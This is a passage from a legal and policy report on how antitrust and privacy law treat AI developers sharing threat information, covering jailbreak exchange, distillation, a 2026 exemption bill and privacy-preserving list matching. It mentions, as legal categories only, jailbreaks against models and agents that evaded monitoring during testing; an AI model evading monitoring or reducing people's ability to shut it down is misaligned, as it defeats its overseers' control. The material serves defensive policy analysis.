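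The chapter on information exchange in the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treats some exchanges as restricting competition "by object", which means the Commission doesn't need to prove any effect on the market. Exchanges about future prices or commercial strategy are typical examples. In 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed, in a case about Portuguese banks, that an exchange can fall into this category even without a wider cartel. For other exchanges, the Commission has to show an actual or likely effect, which depends on how concentrated the market is and on how recent, detailed and sensitive the information is. The guidelines suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as combining figures from several companies or giving the information only to a "clean team" whose members take no part in commercial decisions.

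An exchange that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3) if it brings economic or technical benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. A safer model plausibly benefits consumers. Necessity is harder to show, because a developer can almost always describe an attack without revealing its prices or launch plans.

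Companies normally have to assess their own conduct, but they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new or unresolved question. The Commission chooses which requests to answer, and its letter doesn't bind courts or national competition authorities. It can act quickly in an emergency, as it did in April 2020 when it sent the trade association Medicines for Europe a comfort letter about cooperation to prevent shortages of medicines for COVID-19 patients. It doesn't appear to have issued a letter about AI threat sharing. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity encourages organisations to exchange cyber threat information voluntarily, but it doesn't exempt them from competition law.

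#### Meetings with the AI Office

The AI Office is part of the Commission, but it can't waive competition law, so a meeting it organises gives participants no immunity from Article 101. Government involvement is a full defence only if the law or the authorities required the conduct and left the companies no real choice. Encouragement from an official may reduce a fine, but it doesn't make the conduct legal. If A announced its next launch date at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, B would face much the same problem as if A had told it privately.

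The AI Office can still reduce the risk by setting a narrow agenda, keeping minutes and stopping any discussion that strays into commercial plans. Companies can also give sensitive details to the AI Office separately and let it issue a general warning. Reporting a serious incident creates little risk because the recipient is a regulator and the law requires the report.

### Four messages under both systems

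Suppose companies A and B both sell their models in the United States and the EU, and A is thinking of sending B each of the messages in the table.

| A's message to B | Section 1 | 2015 Act | Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This email address and payment card belonged to an account that sent phishing emails." | Low risk | Probably exempt | Low risk |
| "This jailbreak works on our model, and this filter stops it." | Low risk | Depends on what the jailbreak does | Low risk |
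| "We'll release our next model on March 3 with these safeguards." | Substantial risk | Launch date not exempt | High risk, possibly a restriction by object |
| "Let's all refuse this customer." | High risk, possibly illegal per se | Not exempt | High risk, probably a restriction by object |

The fingerprints of the phishing account are much like the information in the cement case. B learns who may be trying to misuse its service and remains free to decide what to do. Phishing also falls under the 2015 Act, because the emails trick people into giving attackers access to their accounts. The answer could change if A sent a list of 50,000 suspended accounts and what each customer had bought, because most of those customers might be innocent and B's sales staff could use the list to seek business.

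A jailbreak and a filter that blocks it are technical information about a current weakness. The company that receives them can test the jailbreak and install the filter, write a better one or do nothing. If the jailbreak makes an agent leak files, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 probably covers both the jailbreak and the filter, since the filter is a defensive measure. A biological jailbreak probably falls outside that Act, but the exchange would still have a strong defence under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it improves both companies' products without revealing their plans.

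The risk would rise if A and B agreed that neither would build anything better than the shared filter. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in 2021 for a similar agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had the technology to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, and they colluded to avoid competing on it. AI developers can likewise compete on how well they protect the public. An agreement on a common minimum leaves each of them free to do more, unlike one on a common maximum.

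The planned release date is risky to share because it concerns the future, and Felstead gives projected release dates as an example of commercially sensitive information. If B knows that A won't launch until March, it can relax its own schedule, raise its prices for the next two months or hurry to launch first. Under section 1, a court would still have to find an agreement and weigh its effects, and one unwanted message from A might not establish an agreement. Under Article 101, B could be liable if it received the message and stayed silent. Details of the safeguards can also be commercially useful, because B may do less on its own safeguards if it learns that A's filter will be weak.

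A can usually share the useful warning without the commercial plan. It could write, "Models with this ability can plan an attack on a company network, and a filter on individual requests misses the attack because it is spread over many requests." B would then know what to test and what kind of filter to build. If the timing matters for public safety, A can tell the AI Office or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, neither of which sells a competing model.

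The proposal to refuse one customer is the most dangerous message because it would replace competitors' separate decisions with a joint one, which is a boycott. American courts no longer condemn every boycott automatically, but they are especially strict when powerful companies cut a rival off from something it needs to compete. A company that distils other developers' models may be such a rival. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against fashion designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. It held that the boycott would be illegal even if the copying was also illegal. AI developers who want to jointly refuse to serve distillers would have to explain why their case is different.

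Developer A can lawfully refuse the customer on its own and send Developer B the evidence of what the customer did. B should then check its own records and reach its own decision. If B also refuses the customer, the two refusals are parallel but not necessarily an agreement. This check also protects innocent customers who happen to match a shared indicator. The position is different if a government orders all developers to refuse a customer, for instance through sanctions, because they are then obeying the law.

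#### Leaving competitors out

An exchange can also harm the companies it excludes. Singh raises this concern about Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. Google could secure its browser before smaller rivals could secure theirs, and CrowdStrike got access that smaller security companies didn't. Singh warns that a court might see this as a joint refusal to deal with the excluded companies.

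The same argument could apply to the Frontier Model Forum if membership gave the six companies information that a smaller developer needed to sell a safe model. The argument would be harder to make about jailbreaks than about Mythos, because an outsider can look for jailbreaks in its own model. Clear membership criteria based on security would help the Forum defend itself, as would its plan to share with non-members.

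### What company lawyers fear

Felstead (2025) argues that it isn't clear that legitimate safety collaboration would break existing law. Sharing incident reports and testing each other's models are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and a court would probably uphold most such projects under the rule of reason. Investigations are also expensive, so the agencies don't open one merely because competitors have talked. But the law may still discourage sharing, because a company may decide that the legal bills, distraction and bad publicity would outweigh the benefits.

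Suppose A's lawyers see a 1% chance that an arrangement leads to a lawsuit, and expect the defence to cost $20 million even if A wins. The expected cost is $200,000. B gets most of the benefit from A's warnings, so a cautious lawyer can reasonably advise A to send nothing, even though A would almost certainly win. American plaintiffs can also claim three times their losses and demand internal documents during the case. A message written as a technical warning might look like a discussion of strategy when a plaintiff's lawyer presents it years later.

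Just Security reports that the law isn't clear enough for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact colleagues at other companies directly, and that researchers with little time may not bother to ask for a legal review. It adds that employees of some leading developers often give this reason in off-the-record discussions. The article was written by people who helped develop a proposed antitrust exemption, so they have an interest in the problem looking serious, and companies may prefer to blame the law for a reluctance that is partly commercial. In contrast, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a commentary by Miller, a practising lawyer, argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

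The lapse of the 2015 Act in autumn 2025 was a small test of how much legal protection matters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to examine their arrangements immediately and determine whether they could continue. Yet Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's ISAC, said that the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. His account is fairly credible because it weakens the case for renewing the law, which he supports. But the lapse lasted only six weeks, members had shared for years, and many expected a renewal. AI developers would be starting a new kind of exchange, so they may need more reassurance than the health sector's members did.

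#### Asking in advance

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department can also decline to answer. Felstead suggests that this may explain why AI developers had not asked for a review by 2025, since a refusal to answer would leave them more worried than before. A favourable answer doesn't prevent the department from changing its mind later or private parties from suing.

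Just Security objects that reviews often take months, which is far too slow for an urgent threat. That is a good reason not to request a review of each message, but a company could request a single review of a standing procedure. The Forum spent a year preparing its agreement, so a review of several months could have fit into that time. The department can also work faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it aimed to answer urgent requests within seven days.

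The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers another partial protection. Companies that notify the agencies of a qualifying joint venture can limit any damages to the actual loss, and courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. A qualifying venture can include collecting and exchanging research information. But it must be based on a contract, and the Act excludes agreements on output and unnecessary exchanges about prices or marketing. The Forum's members have a written agreement, so they could explore this route for technical sharing, though it would help much less with an informal call between two researchers.

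#### The enforcement record

No competition authority is publicly known to have challenged an exchange of AI threat information. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem. Enforcers on both sides of the Atlantic are investigating AI markets, but Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes their concern as the risk that companies will monopolise key parts of the industry.

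A private lawsuit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The alleged agreement concerns output, so a victory for the plaintiffs wouldn't make it illegal to share a jailbreak. But the case will give company lawyers a concrete reason to worry about any record of competitors discussing the abilities of unreleased models.

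The lack of enforcement is only weak evidence that sharing is legally safe, because cautious companies may have avoided everything an enforcer would challenge. The Forum's members, for example, have been more cautious about distillation than the law seems to require. They hesitated even to discuss how to recognise distillers, though such a discussion would resemble the lawful exchange of information about dishonest cement buyers. Their refusal to discuss joint countermeasures is easier to justify, given the law on boycotts.

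## The dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI developers

On July 23, 2026, two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress introduced a bill that would exempt some cooperation between AI developers from antitrust law. It would let developers exchange information about certain serious risks and agree to delay or limit a model. Most of these exchanges are probably lawful already, but an agreement to delay a model might be illegal per se. The exemption would therefore have a much larger legal effect on agreements to delay or limit models than on information sharing. People on both sides of the debate often argue as if the bill covered only one of the two.

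### The six covered risks

The sponsors are Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, follows the model of the 2015 Act but applies to six risks from AI:

- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs could steal, distil, weaponise or deploy the AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
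- the AI could substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- it could disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health
- it could substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
- it could improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes
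- outsiders could gain unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

This list would cover much of what the 2015 Act leaves out. The table applies both definitions to several kinds of threat information, and its answers are inferences from the definitions' wording.

| Threat information | 2015 Act | New bill |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that gets real help with a biological weapon | Probably not | Yes |
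| A finding that an unreleased model could help make such a weapon | Probably not | Yes |
| An account of agents that evaded monitoring during a test | Only if they also attacked a system | Yes, if they substantially reduced the developer's control |
| Accounts that a Chinese state laboratory used for distillation | Arguably | Yes, if the threat to national security is significant |
| Accounts that a private Chinese company used for distillation | Arguably | Uncertain |
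| Accounts that ran fake dating profiles | Probably not | Probably not |

The uncertainty about private Chinese companies is awkward because the sponsors promote the bill mainly as a response to Chinese distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of distillation in February, are companies, not government bodies. Developers that exchanged information about those companies might have to show either that the Chinese state owned, controlled or directed the companies, or that the access created a substantial risk of another listed harm, for example because the copied model could help make weapons.

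### Conditions for exchanging information

Companies could exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, without notifying anyone. They would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, meaning that only an insubstantial part of what they do could serve another purpose.

A recipient would also have to use the information for that purpose and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. If developer A warns developer B about an unreleased model's abilities, B could meet this condition by restricting the warning to safety staff who have no say in launch dates. If B forwards it to the sales department, B would lose the exemption, though A may keep it. The Forum's agreement already limits how members may use what they receive, but the bill would give each recipient a legal reason to have controls it can show a court.

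Companies still couldn't use an exchange to fix prices, divide markets, monopolise, boycott anyone, or share prices and costs. The equivalent list in the 2015 Act also rules out sharing customer lists and plans for future competition, but the new bill omits both restrictions. The omissions are practical, since companies can hardly discuss a joint delay without mentioning release dates, and a list of distillers' accounts is a kind of customer list. But a launch date included with a real warning would be harder to judge than under the 2015 Act.

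### Conditions for delaying a model

A separate clause of the bill would let competitors agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, again only to reduce a covered risk. Before starting, they would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

Suppose tests at three developers suggest that their next models could help someone make a dangerous virus. The three notify the department on Monday morning that they plan to hold the models back for 60 days, and they begin the delay at noon. The bill doesn't require the department's approval or a waiting period. It also sets no maximum length, so the developers could propose a delay of two years instead.

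The government would have to keep the notice from the public, and the department could use it only in connection with a possible injunction. The department apparently couldn't forward the notice to CAISI so that testers could look for the same ability in a fourth developer's model, even though few documents would contain more useful threat information.

The list of conduct that stays forbidden applies only to exchanges of information. Companies that used a delay to disguise price fixing would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but the list's limited scope could matter for boycotts. If six developers agree to refuse service to a distiller, they arguably limit the use of their models, and they might defend the refusal as a restriction for which they had given notice. That defense could easily fail because courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

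### Burden of proof and injunctions

A company that is sued would have to prove that it probably acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. If A's files contained a message from a product manager welcoming the 60-day delay because A's new model wasn't ready, A would have to convince the court that this motive played no substantial part.

Distillation is a harder case because every developer that blocks a distiller also protects its own revenue. A strict reading of the exclusive-purpose test could therefore exclude the cooperation that the sponsors most want. A court would more likely treat the protected revenue as a welcome side effect than as the company's purpose, but a cautious lawyer couldn't rely on that outcome.

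The burden of proof also limits how much the bill would reassure companies. In the earlier example, A's lawyers put the expected cost of a lawsuit at $200,000. If the exemption halved both the chance of a lawsuit and the cost of defending it, that figure would fall to $50,000. Some cost would remain because a plaintiff could still demand the documents that show why A acted.

Under the bill, the attorney general could ask a court to stop cooperation that violates antitrust law if the companies fail to prove their purpose. The court could stop even well-meant cooperation if the attorney general shows that it is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. A five-month joint delay would probably require a judge to choose between competing forecasts of its effect on those risks, since Meserole put the American lead over foreign models at about four to six months. The department could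 argue that the delay lets China catch up, and the companies could reply that a model they haven't released is much harder to distil.

None of this would change European law. Developers that jointly delayed a model they sell worldwide would still risk a fine under Article 101.

### Progress through Congress

Latta offered an early version in June as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, to which members often try to attach other measures. That version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required companies planning a delay to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could end the companies' protection by determining that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

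Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill on July 13. Its text, printed below an unrelated tribute in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), drops the requirement to notify the FTC. Both amendments protected exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, while the bill of July 23 expressly protects the agreement to delay. The bill also has a court, not an agency, decide whether companies acted in good faith. Over five weeks, these changes broadened the exemption for delays and removed the FTC's role in policing it.

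The Senate ordered the July 13 amendment to lie on the table, a routine step that leaves it available for a later vote. On September 15, Bloomberg, in a report carried by Claims Journal, cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the legislation was now part of a defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, before negotiations. Both reports place the exemption in a defence bill at some stage, but Gold's past tense and the word "sought" in the headline suggest that it may not have remained there.

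The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the defence bill still contains it. In September, Bloomberg gave any AI proposal a slim chance of passing before the end of the year, partly because Congress expected to spend its short post-election session on the Pentagon's budget. A clause in a defence bill has a better chance than a separate AI bill, unless its opponents get it removed.

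### The case for an exemption

Schnabel and Crane, who helped develop the proposal, make a detailed case for it in Just Security. They would welcome guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC but think companies need more. A statement about how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law can't stop a customer or a state from suing. They point out that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity left enough uncertainty that Congress passed the 2015 Act 20 months later.

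They also argue that some useful precautions work only if competitors take them together. Suppose three American companies finish equally capable models in the same month, and one of them limits access to trusted partners so that Chinese developers can't distil its model. If the other two release theirs to everyone, Chinese developers can distil those instead. Similarly, a company that gives government testers 90 days with a new model, rather than the 30 requested in a recent executive order, may lose customers to a rival that gives only 30. Each company might accept the longer wait if the others did too. But an agreement to wait could count as a restriction of output, and Schnabel and Crane warn that courts rarely accept public safety as a justification.

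A handout from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists Google among the bill's supporters, along with a software trade association and the health sector's ISAC. It does not list OpenAI or Anthropic, but the list is incomplete.

### The September talks and the call for a slowdown

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to hold back the most advanced AI systems while researchers study the dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly endorsed it. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate the slowdown, and that he warned AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months.

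Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said at a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been talking with Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks. According to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, he also said the three companies didn't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment.

Whether Lehane is right depends on what the companies were discussing, which the report doesn't specify. They can probably exchange jailbreaks, test results and accounts of incidents without a waiver. If they agreed on when to release their models, OpenAI would be taking a serious legal risk. His statement is weak evidence of what the law allows, because a company already in talks with two competitors has a good reason not to suggest that it needs permission. But it does suggest that fear of antitrust law hasn't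 stopped the three largest developers from talking.

### The suspicion that incumbents want protection

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded the same day. Godoy reports that Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulation would keep challengers out. He called this a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

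The reasoning is stronger than the word "suspicious" suggests. If leading developers slow down under an exemption while others remain free to compete, a challenger can overtake them. If regulation makes market entry expensive but the leaders may not cooperate, they still have to compete with one another. With both the exemption and the regulation, they could slow down together without fear of newcomers. A slowdown would also reduce the almost weekly release of new models, which Ferguson cited in August as evidence of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

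Other administration officials share the suspicion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond sharing threat information. President Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax" the day before Ferguson spoke, so the companies had few allies in the White House.

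Two Republican senators rejected an antitrust exemption for AI developers at a hearing on September 15, according to a Politico item reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). Josh Hawley refused to let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". Ted Cruz accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly and added that a company about to destroy the world could simply stop.

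A post on X, apparently by Amodei and archived by The Code, responds to the charge of entrenchment. It argues that Anthropic's preferred plan would slow only the very best models and let companies that are catching up continue, which would hurt the leaders' business. It also points out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, largely spares smaller companies.

### Critics who prefer other routes

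Many competition experts oppose an exemption without accusing the companies of bad faith. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most of those it quoted rejected a special exemption, but several wanted guidance or quick answers from the agencies about specific plans. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. Another argued that agencies can correct outdated guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law, and a third suggested that a standards body could work within the current rules.

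Miller counts four existing routes to joint safety work, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a "ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks, for use until Washington provides leadership. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, wants Congress to regulate AI. She called large technology companies' earlier attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

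### The objections applied to information sharing

The objection that an exemption would entrench large developers is weak when applied to a plain exchange of threat information. If one developer tells another about a proxy address or a jailbreak, neither has to produce less, and it becomes no harder for new companies to enter the market. Large developers could still harm small ones by sharing such information only among themselves. The bill wouldn't require them to include anyone, but it would give exchanges with startups the same protection, and startups have less money for legal advice.

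Critics who say existing law is sufficient are mostly right about these exchanges. Even Schnabel and Crane presume that some sharing of AI security information is already lawful. An exemption would still have some value as reassurance, because the Forum's members have been reluctant even to discuss how to recognise distillation.

The agencies could provide much of that reassurance sooner. They already have an open inquiry into guidelines for competitors, and a short statement that jailbreaks, indicators and incident accounts are normally lawful to exchange would answer the question company lawyers ask most often. It couldn't stop private lawsuits, as Schnabel and Crane point out, but a plaintiff would have trouble showing how an exchange of attackers' network addresses harmed competition, so the remaining risk is small. An exemption for information sharing would be a modest improvement with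 little danger of abuse, but developers shouldn't wait for it before sharing threat information.

### The objections applied to joint slowdowns

Unlike information sharing, a joint slowdown has no low-risk route under existing law. The Justice Department could say that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular delay, but customers and states could still sue, and a court might condemn the agreement without weighing its safety benefits. Schnabel and Crane's argument about the limits of guidance is therefore much stronger for a slowdown than for information sharing.

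The danger of abuse is also much greater. Suppose three leading developers each plan to spend $10 billion on training their next model. If they agree to wait a year, they postpone $30 billion of spending and can keep selling their current models without worrying that one of the others will release a better one. They might sincerely fear the next generation of models and still profit greatly from the delay. This would make the exclusive purpose hard to prove and a false claim of good faith tempting.

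Amodei's plan could avoid this outcome if challengers stayed free to catch up. But the bill doesn't limit delays to the best models. Three leaders could invite every serious challenger to join the agreement, or use the exemption while a separate law made it harder for newcomers to start.

As Cruz suggested, a worried company could stop alone, and one that expects a catastrophe has good reason to. But this doesn't remove the danger if two other developers continue, and the company loses customers and influence to them. A government order to all developers would address both problems, raise little difficulty under antitrust law, and bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. However, no federal law provides for such an order, and the president opposes AI guardrails.

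Notice alone would be a weak safeguard if Congress allowed joint delays. Congress could require the Justice Department's approval, with technical advice from CAISI, and make each approval expire after 90 days unless the companies show that the risk remains. In urgent cases, companies could begin a short delay immediately and seek approval afterward. Congress could also require publication of the notice once the danger has passed.

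### Where the debate runs the two together

Supporters of the bill tend to describe only the exchange of information. The handout from Senator Adam Schiff's office says companies could share threat information and assistance, but does not mention delaying a model. It also says companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action, while the bill requires notice only for delays and other limits on AI. Bloomberg's September summary also described a narrow exemption for sharing information.

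Opponents tend to make the reverse mistake, applying objections about a slowdown to threat sharing as well. Ferguson was responding to Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Hawley's accusation of collusion hardly fits an exchange of attackers' email addresses. Politico nonetheless reported that the senators had rejected exemptions for discussions about making AI safer, which would include both slowdowns and threat sharing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce concluded that almost none of its experts wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but it had asked them only about slowing or coordinating releases, so their answers give no reason to reject an exemption for sharing jailbreaks or incident accounts.

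Schnabel and Crane openly combine the two because they see both as parts of one collective-action problem. But much of their evidence that companies are afraid concerns conversations between researchers, while their clearest example of a legal barrier is an agreement to limit output. Evidence that researchers are afraid to call each other supports protecting those calls, but it doesn't show that companies should also be free to agree on a release date.

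The bill treats exchanges and delays in separate clauses, so Congress could pass one without the other. If the sponsors kept the delay clause and lost the whole exemption as a result, this might most affect small developers that only wanted to ask a larger one about a jailbreak.

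## Protecting user data, trade secrets and dangerous material when sharing

Competition law may allow developer A to warn developer B, but A still can't simply send everything it knows. The phishing group's conversations are private communications, and some may quote victims who never used A's service. A frank account of how A missed the group could help someone sue A, and a working jailbreak sent to B could be stolen. Companies can reduce each of these risks, but usually by removing some of the detail that makes the warning useful.

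### What a developer may tell a rival about its users

American privacy law distinguishes what people write from their account records. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Neither kind of service may generally disclose the contents of customers' communications, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production*. Congress defined both broadly so that the law would still apply as technology changed, according to Lawfare.

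*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that under the Stored Communications Act, prompts and responses are the contents of communications, and AI companies are providers of electronic communication services, remote computing services, or both. Courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and a chat with a model works in much the same way. A federal agent seeking a warrant for ChatGPT data also cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have reused a template. In 2024, a California appeals court read the Act more narrowly, holding that it didn't protect content that Snap and Meta also used for their own business. The state's supreme court then agreed to review that ruling, so a careful AI company would assume that the Act applies.

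The Act allows a provider to give account records to any private party. A can therefore tell B which email address, network address and payment card the phishing group used, but it needs an exception to pass on what the group wrote. Even a summary may need an exception, because "contents" includes information about a communication's substance or meaning. A also needs an exception to give a government any account records, even the email address. One exception covers emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury, and in the text published by FindLaw it applies to contents as well as records.

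One exception lets a provider disclose contents if the user consents. AI companies' privacy policies usually reserve a right to share data to prevent fraud, but a court may not accept a sentence in a long policy as consent to send conversations to a competitor. Another exception lets a provider disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. This exception fits distillation better than it fits a phishing group that has already moved to B. In February, OpenAI published part of a scam operation's status report, so its lawyers evidently believed that some exception applied.

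The 2015 Act gives clearer permission. It lets companies share cyber threat indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so the older statute doesn't stop them from sharing a prompt that asks for malware. They must first remove any personal information they know is there, unless it is directly related to the threat. This permission has the same limits as the Act's antitrust exemption, so it probably doesn't cover biological jailbreaks. It will lapse with the rest of the Act unless Congress renews it.

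Sharing user conversations by mistake could be expensive. Someone who wins a claim under the Stored Communications Act receives at least $1,000, although some courts first require proof of actual loss. If A sent B the conversations of the roughly 10,000 innocent accounts flagged in the earlier example, and every account holder won a claim, the minimum would be about $10 million.

#### The EU's data protection law

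The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, so A needs a legal basis for sharing either an email address or a conversation. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires that A has a legitimate aim, that the sharing is necessary for that aim, and that the person's rights do not outweigh it. The regulation's recitals list fraud prevention and network security as legitimate aims. A warning about one email address and one card would probably pass this test. Sharing two weeks of conversations would probably fail the necessity requirement, because B can find the accounts without them.

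Some data is harder to share. A private company may process data about criminal offences only where EU or national law authorises it, so a shared list of suspected fraudsters may need specific legal authorisation. When A handles data for a business customer, it normally has to follow that customer's instructions and can't decide alone to reuse the data. Conversation logs may also contain victims' private messages. At least 25,000 people wrote to the fake dating profiles that ran on Claude, and sending the logs to other AI companies would have spread their messages further.

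| What A sends B | Stored Communications Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's email address and payment fingerprint | Allowed between private companies | Probably allowed for a specific threat |
| The attacker's prompts | Need an exception | Hard to justify in bulk |
| Conversations that include victims' messages | Need an exception | Hardest to justify |
| A jailbreak that A's own testers wrote | Not a customer's communication | Usually contains no personal data |

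The last row may help explain why the Forum's published examples of sharing include jailbreak repositories but not account indicators. Companies can write and test jailbreaks without using anything a customer typed.

#### Why a hash can still identify someone

One developer could send another hashes of email addresses instead of the addresses themselves, but this protects people less than it seems to. The recipient can hash its own customer list in the same way and identify any customer whose hash matches. For the recipient, that hash is personal data. The recipient may also be able to recover the addresses behind hashes that match none of its customers. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, the older but still common type of network address, and a graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Email addresses are harder to list completely, but the recipient can try every address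 in a leaked marketing database.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient has a reasonable way to identify the person. The ruling helps when the recipient is a research group with no customer list, but not much when it is another AI company that wants the codes in order to find people. The company sharing the data, which knows whom the codes stand for, must also tell its users in advance what kinds of recipient may get their data.

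### Comparing lists without revealing them

Private set intersection lets two parties learn which entries their lists have in common and nothing else about each other's list. De Cristofaro (2016) gives the example of a government with a list of terrorism suspects and an airline with a flight's passenger list. They want to know whether a suspect is on the flight, but the government won't hand over its list and the airline shouldn't hand over all its passengers' names.

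Suppose A has banned Ana, Ben and Cara, and B's customers are Ben, Dev and Eli. A public rule turns each email address into a number. Each company also chooses a secret number, 3 for A and 5 for B. To lock an entry, a company raises it to the power of its secret number, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder. When both companies lock an entry, the result is the same whichever goes first. For example, Ben's number is 2. If A goes first, 2³ is 8, which leaves 8, and B then locks the 8. Since 8⁵ is 32,768, the remainder is 16. If B goes first, 2⁵ is 32, which leaves 9, and A then locks the 9. Since 9³ is 729, the remainder is again 16.

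| Entry | Public number | After the owner's lock | After both locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (A's list) | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Ben (A's list) | 2 | 8 | **16** |
| Cara (A's list) | 12 | 3 | 13 |
| Ben (B's list) | 2 | 9 | **16** |
| Dev (B's list) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Eli (B's list) | 13 | 4 | 18 |

B sends A its locked list (9, 2, 4), and A adds its own lock and returns the results in the same order (16, 8, 18). A also sends B its own locked list (4, 8, 3), and B adds its lock to get (12, 16, 13). B sees 16 in both results and knows that it stands for Ben, but can't tell that the other two customers on A's list are Ana and Cara. A has learned only that B entered three customers, and B can now tell A about the match. Numbers this small are easy to unlock by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent from another branch of mathematics. Ten million customers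 would still be manageable, since at 32 bytes each, B's locked list would be about 320 megabytes.

A variant for larger groups, described in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2026), reveals only the network addresses that several participants have seen. It would suit distillation cases. Three developers who each receive 800,000 requests from one network of accounts could find out which addresses they have in common while keeping the rest of their traffic private.

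The method can't stop a participant from entering false data. If A wanted to know which law firms use B's model, it could add the firms' addresses to its list of "banned" accounts and ask B to report every match. The companies would need a limit on the number of entries and an auditor who can check that each one refers to a real ban. A match doesn't show what Ben did, so A still has to send some context. The match is also personal data under the GDPR.

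No AI developer is publicly known to use private set intersection to compare banned accounts. The mathematics works in practice, since Google has used a version of it to warn people whose passwords have leaked. CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, planned to add it to a future version of the MISP threat-sharing platform. The Forum has six companies and an agreement in place, so a trial on one category of fraud would be a reasonable next step.

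#### Fingerprints of prompts

Because private set intersection finds only exact matches, an attacker can evade it by rewording a prompt. In *Cross-Service Threat Intelligence in LLM Services using Privacy-Preserving Fingerprints*, Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) propose a fingerprint that still matches after a prompt is reworded. They work at Microsoft, where privacy rules can prevent the sharing of suspicious prompts even between the company's own services.

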